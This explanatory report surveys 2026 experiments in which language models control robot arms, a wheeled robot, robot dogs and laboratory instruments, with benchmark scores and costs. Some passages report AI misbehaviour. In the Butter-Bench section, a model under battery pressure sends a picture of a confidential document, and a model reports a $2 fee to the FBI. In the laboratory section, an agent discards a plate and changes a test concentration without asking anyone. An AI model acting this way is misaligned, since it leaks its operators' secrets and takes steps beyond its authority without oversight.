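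### An agent that wrote programs

*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) reported far higher scores on LIBERO using Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that had almost always failed in Anthropic's direct test of the arm. The model ran in a harness designed for programming, where it wrote a script for each task, ran it in the simulator, studied the result and revised the script. It solved 70.6% of 120 tasks within ten tries each, and 84.9% when it could continue until it gave up.

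The agent had information that Anthropic's models lacked. The simulator gave it the exact positions of the objects and the gripper, and reported whether each attempt succeeded. The agent could also reset the scene and start again.

Access to coordinates helped the agent put a bowl on a cabinet. After a failed grasp, it compared the bowl's coordinates and found that the bowl had moved about 5 centimetres as the gripper approached. It concluded that the gripper was pushing the bowl away, and changed the script to descend from directly above. It solved the task on the fifth attempt. A model with only camera images would first have had to notice the movement and estimate its size.

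The 84.9% is also closer to best-case success than to reliability, because the agent could keep trying, whereas a real robot can't reset the scene after it drops a plate.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write programs without being told where objects are. The researchers' agent used vision software to locate objects and could revise its program during a run, but could not restart. They tested it on 30 LIBERO tasks with altered instructions or swapped object positions.

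| Test | How the model located objects | What it produced | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues, 40 tasks | Camera images | One gripper movement at a time | 0–5.5% |
| The same with a cursor, 10 tasks (Mythos Preview) | Camera images, plus the name and distance of a chosen object | One gripper movement at a time | 32% |
| Tsui and colleagues, 120 tasks | Exact coordinates | Programs, up to ten tries | 70.6% |
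| Fu and colleagues, 30 altered tasks | Vision software | Programs, revised during one run | 12–26% |

The tasks and models differ, so the table can't show exactly how much each advantage contributed. But the low scores Fu and colleagues reported make it unlikely that writing programs was the main reason for the 84.9%. Exact coordinates and repeated tries probably mattered more.

Ready-made functions also help. In a separate comparison of 12 models, Fu and colleagues found that success fell as they removed exact positions, then functions that combined several steps, and finally examples of how to use the basic functions. Letting the models revise their programs recovered some of the loss. Adding camera images to the feedback lowered scores, while adding a written description of what had changed in the scene raised them.

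In another simulator, Tsui and colleagues' agent never inserted a peg into a hole, even with exact coordinates, because its commands could not align the two precisely enough.

### Programs that return control to the model

In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with different control interfaces. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, with some guidance from a person, wrote tools for whole movements, such as picking an object up and placing it elsewhere. Four models succeeded in 53% of attempts at five simulated tasks when they used these tools, compared with 18% when they directed the robot's fingertips themselves.

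One task accounted for much of the gain. The models swapped two blocks in 19 of 20 attempts with the tools and never without them, partly because the tools included a procedure suited to that task. On the other four tasks, the models succeeded in 42.5% of attempts with the tools and 22.5% without them.

The tools worked best when the model could check the result of each movement before choosing the next. Two of the models also wrote complete programs in advance, using the same tools, and let them run unattended. Such programs can react quickly but can't handle problems the model didn't foresee. They succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 56% when the same two models made a new decision after each tool call.

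But higher-level interfaces are not always better for the newest models. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 92.1% of simulated memory tasks when it controlled the gripper directly. Another system that used GPT-6 Astra only as a planner had a reported success rate of 79.1%, although the two systems differed in other ways. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model succeeded in 786 of 800 attempts at altered LIBERO tasks, moving the gripper without a VLA but with calibrated cameras and maximum reasoning.

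A model still needs a ready-made controller to move a robot's legs. The Galbot Team asked GPT-6 Astra to plan a humanoid's movements in detail, with 1,625 numbers per call, while other software kept the joints on the planned path. None of its five attempts reached the end of an obstacle course that a specialised motion generator crossed in 13 seconds. The last attempt covered 30 seconds of movement and took 250 calls averaging 40 seconds each, so the simulator was paused for nearly three hours.

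## Errands, robot dogs and laboratory equipment

Many machines can move without a language model. A wheeled robot can steer around a chair by itself, the manufacturer's software moves a robot dog's legs, and a laboratory instrument runs a built-in program on command. A model in charge of such a machine still has to plan, navigate and detect when something has gone wrong. It often also has to write the software that connects it to the machine.

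### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test planning separately from movement. The researchers, from Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a TurtleBot 4, a wheeled robot with a tray and no arms, and gave it errands that led up to the request "pass the butter".

The robot's own software mapped the rooms, avoided obstacles and planned paths. The model could drive a set distance, turn, go to a point on the map, take a photo, return to the charger and exchange messages with people on Slack. After every movement, the model received new pictures and an updated map.

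Six models tried each task five times. Three people also drove the robot through a web page, using the same tools and without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. The table shows success rates for the people and the three best models.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
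| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Complete the whole errand in 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had one more success than Claude Opus 4.1 in 30 attempts, which could be chance, but chance can't explain the gap between the models and the people. Extra training for robots did not help. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained to reason about physical spaces, averaged 27%.

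The 4-metre limit forced models to break a long route into stages, but they repeatedly picked points on a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring the walls in between. Sharrock and colleagues attributed even Claude Opus 4.1's 60% to luck, because failed moves could make the robot drift around a corner until the kitchen was within range. They had originally applied the limit to the whole errand, but removed it from that test because models got stuck before reaching the later steps.

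Models also became disoriented after small movements. In one attempt at the package task, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected that a paper bag was the right package and turned the robot for a better look. It turned too far, overcorrected, lost sight of the packages and headed back to base. The researchers counted this as a failure, although they thought looking for more evidence was reasonable.

The social failures were simpler. When the recipient was not at the marked desk, none of the models noticed and asked where the person had gone. Grok 4 announced a delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. The user had asked only for a delivery and a return to the charger, so the model had to infer that it should wait. People failed too, a third of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that the messaging system made the task harder.

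Some mistakes could have damaged the robot. Models tried to drive it down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Even then, one model drove it off the edge while moving closer to photograph the stairs as a warning.

The best-known episode happened during early development, when the charging dock malfunctioned with the battery at 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first recommended that a person check the dock. The harness only repeated the instruction to redock, and after about twenty failed attempts the model was writing pages of mock error messages, therapy notes and a musical about docking. The same model had reported a $2 fee to the FBI in Vending-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure but did not otherwise repeat the behaviour. The older model would probably have avoided the episode too if the harness had passed its first request for help to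 a person.

The researchers later used a low battery to put models under pressure, offering to fix the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, possibly without recognising what it showed. GPT-5 refused to send one but revealed where the laptop was.

All six models date from 2025, so their scores don't describe the models available in December 2026. The weakness in planning routes lasted until at least mid-2026, when newer models failed to steer a robot dog around a loop of office corridors.

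### A robot dog, before and after

Connecting to an unfamiliar machine has become much easier for models. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight employees without robotics expertise, randomly split into two teams, spent a day programming robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and its own skills.

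The teams had to connect a laptop to the dog's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They also had to write a program for steering the dog, track its position, detect the ball and finally make the dog fetch it without human control. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog. There were several ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim and rejected the easiest method, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. The team with Claude still made a simple arithmetic mistake. It told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser caught the dog in time.

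Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could do it alone. The times for Opus 4.7 are averages over three trials.

| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
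| Those four and one more | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Program that brings the ball back | No | No | No |

The ratio of about 19 to 1 between the model and the faster team reflects more than skill. The people were beginners who had to read, discuss and type. In the later trials, a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to start the next task. The change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7 is more informative, because the older model had failed to connect. According to Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. The tasks are mostly programming, so general progress in programming probably explains much of the gain.

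### Why the ball was harder than the sensors

A program that reads images from a camera is easy to check. If no picture arrives, the model can read the error message, change the code and run it again, since the failed attempt leaves the camera unchanged.

Each push moves the ball, so the next push starts from a new position. The controller must measure where the ball went, compare that with where it should have gone, and adjust the next push. This cycle is called *closed-loop control*.

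Small errors matter because the ball is round. If the dog's nose touches a ball of radius R at a distance d to one side of its centre, and friction between them is negligible, the ball leaves at an angle of

arcsin(d/R)

from the intended line. For a ball with a radius of 20 centimetres and an error of 3 centimetres, that is about 9°. After rolling 3 metres, the ball is nearly half a metre off course. A dog that corrected its aim every half metre would have to deal with an error of only about 8 centimetres each time.

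Claude Opus 4.7 could get the robot dog behind the ball, in position to knock it back, but it controlled the pushes poorly. People using the handheld controller managed to nudge the ball back after some practice. Neither team could write a program that did this, although an Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. These successes show that the dog was capable of the task. Slow replies can't explain the failure either, since a finished program runs without the model. The program needs a good rule for turning each error into the next push, and the model had not found one.

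### How a model operates an instrument

Laboratory equipment avoids some of these difficulties because many instruments already output temperatures, volumes or voltages as numbers. With these readings, as with the compass that helped models steer a robot dog, the model doesn't have to judge a picture.

Laboratory equipment is hard to automate partly because each instrument tends to have its own software. *Model Hardware Standard* (2026), a post on Omics! Omics!, a computational biologist's blog, divides laboratory automation into four layers. A *driver* gives one device basic commands, such as "open drawer" or "run program". Orchestration combines these commands into a sequence, perhaps with a robot arm loading the sample. Scheduling decides when each sequence runs, so that nobody opens the drawer during another experiment. Planning turns a scientific question into a procedure.

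On 27 August 2026, Anthropic announced the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a standardised kind of driver that it had begun developing with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre. According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, the driver reduces a device's functions to commands that read or write a value, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". Users add plain-language notes about things the code doesn't reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. From these, the driver produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

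To warm a sample, an agent would look up the permitted range in the file, set a temperature and read the sensor until the sample reached that temperature. For long or fast operations, it can write a program that sends the commands without consulting the model at each step. The standard works with models from any company, but the equipment needs a programmable interface. Forlini (2026) notes in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that some devices lack one.

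Both the goal and the use of AI predate MHS. The essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points to SiLA 2, an established open standard for connecting instruments, and to Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that planned and ran chemistry experiments in 2023. MHS differs mainly in that its device description is written for a language model and includes the safety limits. Outsiders could not evaluate the design at launch because Anthropic announced the standard without publishing the specification. Omics! Omics! called this counterproductive for something meant to become a standard.

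### What the laboratories measured

The most detailed results come from QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers. Its lasers must stay at a very precise frequency, and a vibration or a blocked beam can knock them off it. A laser may then settle at the wrong frequency and look stable. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore the correct frequency. QuEra's earlier recovery program took about 150 seconds and worked 58% of the time, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis of the published trials.

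QuEra let Claude experiment on a test laser through MHS to improve a program that restores the laser after a disturbance. Hundreds of times overnight, separate copies of the model proposed a change, wrote it into the program, ran it and studied the log. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that the resulting program restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials across seven kinds of disturbance. Recovery took about one second for the easiest kind and about 14 seconds for the hardest. The program did not report success in any of the five failed trials.

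The finished program runs without a language model, so the 99.3% measures the reliability of software Claude wrote, not of Claude as an operator. The laser also slipped 43 times on its own during the project, and the program recovered it every time. These recoveries are good evidence from outside the planned tests, but 43 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. QuEra had not yet moved the program from the test laser to its working machines.

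Claude also adjusted twelve settings that control how steadily the laser holds its frequency, and this process still needs the model. With the new settings, the laser did not lose its frequency once in about 19 hours. At the previous rate of 1.6 losses per hour, it would have done so about 30 times. Measurements with an independent instrument showed that Claude's settings matched an expert's across most of the measured range and removed a source of noise that the expert had missed.

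Speed of development is harder to judge. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that QuEra says the work on its earlier program took two to three weeks, whereas Anthropic's announcement gives several months. At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers connected a liquid-handling robot, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras in about eight hours, a job that usually takes a vendor several weeks. They then created six faults, including a missing plate and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved, an encouraging result from a small test.

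Other trials depended more on people:

| Laboratory | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| QuEra | Developed the recovery program by experiment | Set limits, reviewed the work and decided what counted as proof |
| Genentech | Adjusted pipetting speeds for a protein test | Explained that bubbles were causing the errors |
| University of Washington | Watched a reaction that copies DNA | Decided whether to stop it |
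| Tetsuwan Scientific | Detected bubbles and called for a centrifuge | Carried the sample to the centrifuge and back |
| Carnegie Mellon | Rejected a poor result and reran the experiment | Designed the workflow that allowed this |

At Genentech, Claude treated an error caused by bubbles as a software problem and retried in the same well, which made more bubbles. Researchers told it to move to a clean well and mix less, and it followed that advice for the rest of the run. At QuEra, it also failed to diagnose faults in the physical equipment. Numerical readings help a model only if it can identify what could have produced them.

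Many other uses were still plans or early tests. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services as planning support, Danaher as exploring it and Doosan Robotics as testing it. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation software, describes a connector that can correct misplaced labware. The company attributes roughly 80% of its robot-arm errors to misplaced labware. The connector might address that share of errors, but the figure does not measure how often it succeeds.

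QLab, a quantum research laboratory at the University of Maryland, provides evidence that does not depend on MHS. An agent wrote and ran calibration programs on live trapped-ion experiments there and at Duke University. Software checked the agent's commands against set bounds, and an operator gave some guidance.

### Slow decisions and human approval

QuEra's laser is an example of a slow model working with a fast machine. Ordinary electronics correct the frequency within microseconds, the recovery program acts within seconds, and Claude could take much longer to decide what to test next. A model can direct each step itself when the situation will stay the same while it thinks, as with a parked robot or a finished plate of samples. But a ball rolling at half a metre per second would travel more than a metre before the models in Anthropic's other robot tests could send a second command.

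An action can be irreversible even when a model has time to think before taking it. The model that drove towards the stairs was not rushed, and neither was Claude when it retried in the well full of bubbles. Limits in a device's driver can prevent some damage whatever the model decides. At Janelia, for example, these limits stop an agent from using enough laser power to bleach a sample. From 20 January 2027, European Union law will also apply to AI that performs safety functions in machinery, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

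Such limits protect equipment better than they protect experiments. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that an agent can stay within every device's permitted range and still use up a unique sample or spoil a comparison. At Carnegie Mellon, the agent threw away a plate, halved the highest concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and ran the test again without asking anyone. The result was better, and the plate held only a dye in place of a drug.

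At QuEra, Claude often stopped to ask for permission before actions it considered even slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night because nobody was there to approve them. The essay proposes approving a procedure and a budget of materials in advance, so that the agent has to ask only before departing significantly from them. The laboratory would have to decide beforehand whether, for example, halving a concentration counts as significant.

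## Robot arms and hands: success, speed and cost

An object in a robot's hand can slip, tip over or jam while a model decides what to do next, whereas a finished plate of samples stays put. In July 2026, when Berman and colleagues had language models move a robot arm's gripper directly, none completed more than 5.5% of the household tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within weeks people were using it to sort, stack and fold things with real arms, without a robot-specific model in between.

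In the best-known demonstration, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave the model a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to paint. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the results as astonishingly good by the fifth attempt. But painting tolerates small errors, because the bridge is still recognisable if a brushstroke lands a few millimetres off. An error of that size is enough to stop a plug from entering a socket.

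### Why the last few millimetres are hard

Suppose a robot's aim varies randomly in both horizontal directions, with a standard deviation of σ in each, and a part goes in only if it lands within a distance c of the right spot. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of success is

P = 1 − exp(−c² / 2σ²)

If σ is 5 millimetres, a block dropped over a bowl with 50 millimetres to spare almost always lands in it, while a puzzle piece with 2 millimetres to spare goes in about 8% of the time. Halving σ raises the puzzle figure to 27%, and reducing it to 1 millimetre raises it to 86%. Aim that is good enough for the bowl can therefore be almost useless for the puzzle, where a moderate gain in accuracy can make a large difference. Real parts must also be at the right angle, which lowers the odds further.

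A person who misses the hole slides the piece around by touch until it drops in. A robot can search the same way, and if each try has an 8% chance of success, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed about 57% of the time. But a language model may need many seconds to choose each try, and the piece may shift in the robot's fingers whenever it hits the edge.

Contact also creates forces that a position command doesn't specify. If a model tells the gripper to move to a point 3 millimetres below the tabletop, the arm presses on the table like a compressed spring. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, it would press with 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3-kilogram object. That could crush a paper cup or push a part out of the gripper, and a model that receives only camera images can't detect the force until something moves or bends.

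The robot's hand and the object in it often block the cameras' view when the model most needs it. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to put tubes into a rack, during which the tube hid the rack from the nearest camera. GPT-6 Astra moved the robot's other arm so that its wrist camera could provide a side view. This was sensible, but the prompt had recommended it, and the model still failed all 50 of its attempts at the task.

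Some failures come from choosing the wrong grip, which a sentence of advice can fix, although advice can't make a robot's movements more precise. In a simulated test reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*), a model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

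Robot-specific models have trouble with contact too. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains them, found that its general robot model could easily pick up a screwdriver but needed further trial-and-error training to line it up quickly with a small screw. Plugging in network cables and fastening cable ties were similarly difficult, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网.

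### A block in a bowl and a piece in a puzzle

In September 2026, RoboCurve tested language models on an easy task and a precise one, using the same equipment for both. The models controlled two I2RT YAM arms, with one camera overhead and one on each wrist. At every step, the model received the three images and the state of the arms, and chose where each gripper should go.

虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 8. GPT-6 Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20 attempts. In many of the failures, it found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it almost to the right place.

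The difference between 19 and two successes in 20 attempts is far too large to be chance, even with so few attempts. The true success rate is probably between about 75% and almost 100% in the first case, and between about 1% and 32% in the second. It is less clear whether the model, the cameras or the arms caused the loss of accuracy.

Other early results are harder to interpret because each task had only one or two attempts. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the model used a different pair of arms to sort batteries, stack rolled towels into a pyramid, put plastic flowers into a vase and fold a T-shirt into a square. All the attempts listed for these tasks succeeded, including two out of two at putting pens into a holder. The same model failed all 50 of its attempts to fill a pen holder in the simulator that Zhang and colleagues used. The tasks and robots differed, but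 a model that succeeds half the time also has an even chance of a perfect score when a task is tried only once. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) points out that many of the autumn reports concentrated on particular benchmarks or settings and so give only a partial account of what the model can do.

### A ranking against 40 specialised models

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison on RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and a public ranking of 40 robot-specific models. GPT-6 Astra made 50 attempts at each task, 2,100 in all.

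The model received three colour images per turn, the position of each gripper and a description of the task and its scoring, but no depth measurements or object coordinates. It could only move the grippers to a chosen position or give up, and it could make at most 100 tool calls per attempt. The harness kept the full text of the attempt but only the latest two sets of images.

The table shows success rates for five of the models, overall and in each of the benchmark's five task groups. DM0.5, GalaxeaVLA and π0.5 are robot-specific models.

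| Model | Average | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | 30.5% | 4.0% | 8.3% | 38.7% | 31.0% |
| DM0.5 | 19.3% | 11.0% | 16.8% | 19.5% | 47.4% | 2.1% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 14.9% | 12.8% | 20.4% | 32.3% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

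GPT-6 Astra's first place depended heavily on the open-ended tasks, in which the robot must follow instructions given in words or pictures. Averaged over the other four groups, DM0.5 would lead GPT-6 Astra, 23.7% to 20.4%. The language models also had the written task descriptions, and the researchers did not rerun the specialised models with the same text.

The gaps were even wider on single tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts to arrange numbers into the largest possible number, compared with 5% for the best specialised model. In a task based on mahjong, GPT-6 Astra never succeeded, while the best specialised model succeeded 90% of the time. In at least one of its failures, GPT-6 Astra had picked out the correct tile, so it could understand the task without being able to carry it out. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialised model, and in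 one failure it knocked over the blocks it had already stacked while reaching for the next.

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash used the same tools and almost always failed, so the tools alone can't explain GPT-6 Astra's success. DeepSeek-Flash succeeded in 1.9% of a smaller set of attempts.

Giving the model an example didn't help on average, although one widely shared video showed GPT-6 Astra completing a new task on its first attempt after receiving a recording of a person doing it. Zhang and colleagues tested this more systematically with 340 pairs of tasks and layouts. The model succeeded in 22.9% without an example, 17.9% with images and gripper positions from another layout, and 12.9% with a written account of the movements. One possible explanation the researchers list is that the model copied positions that were wrong for the new layout. A small model playing Dungeons & Dragons similarly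 copied the attack in its prompt.

The model was better at learning from its own movements. On eight objects that it could already pick up, it succeeded every time with the camera images upside down. It picked up four of the eight when the researchers reversed the directions of its commands, and three when software shifted each movement by an average of 10 centimetres. In one run, it noticed that it had confused forwards and backwards, and corrected itself. By looking again after each movement, the model can evidently correct large errors, but it isn't yet precise enough to insert a tube.

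A second simulated benchmark, RoboColiseum, produced a similar split. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra nearly tied overall, at 76.3% and 76.0%. According to 华尔街见闻, all four general models tested trailed Paimon, a specialised model, at manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring, but general models did better at following instructions and understanding space.

### Three ways to use GPT-6 Astra

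The training-data company Toloka compared three methods of connecting a general model to a real robot (Toropov, 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). All three used the same two-armed robot and the same low-level controller. In the simpler test, the robot had to put one object into one container. In the harder test, it had to find a named object among three and put it into the correct one of two containers. Each test used 20 fixed scenes.

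For the first method, GPT-6 Astra wrote a conventional control program that used separate vision software to find the object, built a three-dimensional model of the scene and planned a path for the arm. Toropov estimates that one engineer could finish this in a couple of evenings, whereas it used to take several engineers months. The program succeeded in 60% of the simpler scenes and 30% of the harder ones. It was good at finding the right object but failed almost every time with awkward shapes such as clamps, because someone had to anticipate each kind of object.

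In the second method, the model could only choose ready-made movements from text descriptions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 25% of the simpler scenes. Jev, a smaller kind of model that classifies inputs, never succeeded.

In the third method, GPT-6 Astra directed the arm based on what the cameras showed. It succeeded in 18 of the 20 harder scenes (90%), while its own program had succeeded in six. But the team had to adjust for the model's slow replies, and each attempt cost about $5.

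Programs can do much better than they did at Toloka. Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop programs for eight tasks on a real two-armed robot, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026). The programs then ran 30 trials of each task without consulting a model and succeeded in 221 of 240, or 92%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a program may be very reliable on the tasks its developer prepared for and still fail on others, such as one involving a clamp.

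### A humanoid at the piano and the dishwasher

After an October preview with physical robot arms, Artificial Analysis tested models on a simulated humanoid in November. The robot was a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, a camera in its head and two three-fingered hands. Nine models controlled it through coding harnesses, which let them write and run code.

For each task, a model had five practice episodes, each in a different scene, and could save notes and programs. The harness then deleted everything except these files. Each of the ten scored episodes began with a fresh copy of the files and a new room, layout and lighting. The test therefore measured how much a model could learn from five practice episodes and record for later use.

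| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working out an answer and carrying it out | Play a melody on a toy piano; checkmate in one move; add a number on an abacus |
| Picking up and placing | Carry a box to a shelf; put a dish in a dishwasher; load laundry into a washing machine |
| Assembly and tools | Fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor; pour water through a coffee dripper; water plants |
| Moving around | Walk to a goal without disturbing packages |

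GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, came first with 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. The scores include credit for partial progress. GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, so its 39 failures averaged about 26 points. Claude Fable 5.2 fully succeeded in 43 episodes and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Every model reached the walking goal every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was also perfect on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and succeeded in about half its episodes on the chess, shelf, pouring and watering tasks. But in 90 attempts across all nine models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

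Differences in the objects probably explain much of this. Piano keys and abacus beads stay in the same arrangement, so a program from the practice episodes can work again once the robot has lined itself up. Clothes change shape whenever the robot touches them, so a note about where to grip one shirt may be useless for the next. A plate is rigid, but the robot has to hold it by a thin edge and lower it between prongs that the plate may hide.

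The conveyor result is an exception, because the part had to be fully seated on the cart. A model can sometimes fit parts precisely when it can rehearse in advance. But contact can be easier to handle in simulation than in reality, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could do the same job in a factory.

### How quickly the results are changing

Tests on real arms also show a large gain over the autumn. XDOF, a company that builds equipment for robot research, runs a benchmark called Ember-0 with 16 two-armed tasks, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% two months later, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The newer model tied a knot in a rope. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts. XDOF expects models to reach the top of its scale soon,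 although more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts still failed.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many such benchmarks into one rating. Playground, which evaluates robot models, sets its scale so that a lead of D points corresponds to

odds = 10^(D/400)

of getting the higher score when two models take the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2,051. The robot-specific model π0, which led in October 2024, has about 1,250. The gap of about 800 points gives GPT-6.2 Astra odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0.

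These are the odds that one model outscores another, not that a robot will finish a task. A model that completes 12% of a benchmark outscores one that completes 11%, and so does a model that completes 90%. The odds can therefore rise a hundredfold while most of the hard tasks remain unfinished.

The best model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Much of the recent rise came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added 281 points in eight days, multiplying the odds by about five. Because the trend depends on so few releases, the next one could easily change it. Robot-specific models have continued to improve at about the earlier pace.

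Playground also measures the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time, which is easier to relate to actual work. On five benchmarks that it has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in that year, but the leading model's odds of success on them rose 21-fold in the next three months. Playground suspects that developers have begun to train their models for robots, because the newest leading models rate well above what their coding scores would predict, but its results can't confirm this.

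### What a finished task costs

Failures make a robot's work more expensive. If an attempt costs m dollars and succeeds with probability p, and someone can reset the scene after each failure, the average cost of one success is m/p. The same formula gives the average time per success if m is the time each attempt takes.

RoboCurve's cost per run on basic tasks is $0.94 for GPT-6 Astra and $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Blanco, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Robots*). The table combines these prices with the success rates for the block and the bowl, and adds two harder kinds of work. The last row covers the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots, for which Playground gives the cost per completed task.

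| Task | Model | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block into a bowl | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | $0.94 | $0.99 |
| Block into a bowl | Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | $2.12 | $5.30 |
| Named object into the correct container | GPT-6 Astra | 90% | About $5 | About $5.60 |
| Hardest RoboDojo tasks on real robots | Leading language model | 10% | About $11.50 | About $115 |

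On the block task, Claude Fable 5.1 cost a little over twice as much per run as GPT-6 Astra, but more than five times as much per success. If GPT-6 Astra's puzzle attempts also cost $0.94 each, one correctly fitted piece would cost $9.40. The real cost could be higher, because lining up a piece may take more steps than dropping a block.

Each completed task in the last row takes about 30 minutes. Only one attempt in ten succeeds, which suggests that each attempt takes about three minutes and that most of the time and money goes on failures. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continued for a year, the best model would finish about nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each, just by failing less often. If progress returned to its two-year pace, the model would finish only about a quarter of them.

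The attempts would be slow even if they all succeeded. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds for a single reply in one set of measurements, and compares this with a BMW production line that loads a part every 37 seconds. Two replies would take up the whole 37 seconds, before counting any time for the arm to move. The article also reports a trial in which putting a pen into a holder took four hours and cost $55, far more than the averages in the table.

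Better feedback can help a robot finish a task in less time and with fewer planning decisions. In one RoboColiseum experiment, the harness normally reported to the model how far each movement had ended from its target. Without this information, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Success at following instructions dropped from 90% to 80%.

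Another way to save time is to call the large model less often. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system for memory tasks in which GPT-6 Astra chooses the next goal and π0.5 moves the arm towards it. A third, small model checks whether the robot has reached the goal. The system averaged 3.63 calls to GPT-6 Astra and 81 seconds per episode, and succeeded 79% of the time.

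*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often on two-armed tasks when it shared control with π0.5 than when it worked alone. It also used fewer tokens, with 625 million over 50 shared attempts compared with 1.13 billion over 50 attempts alone.

### The case for specialised models

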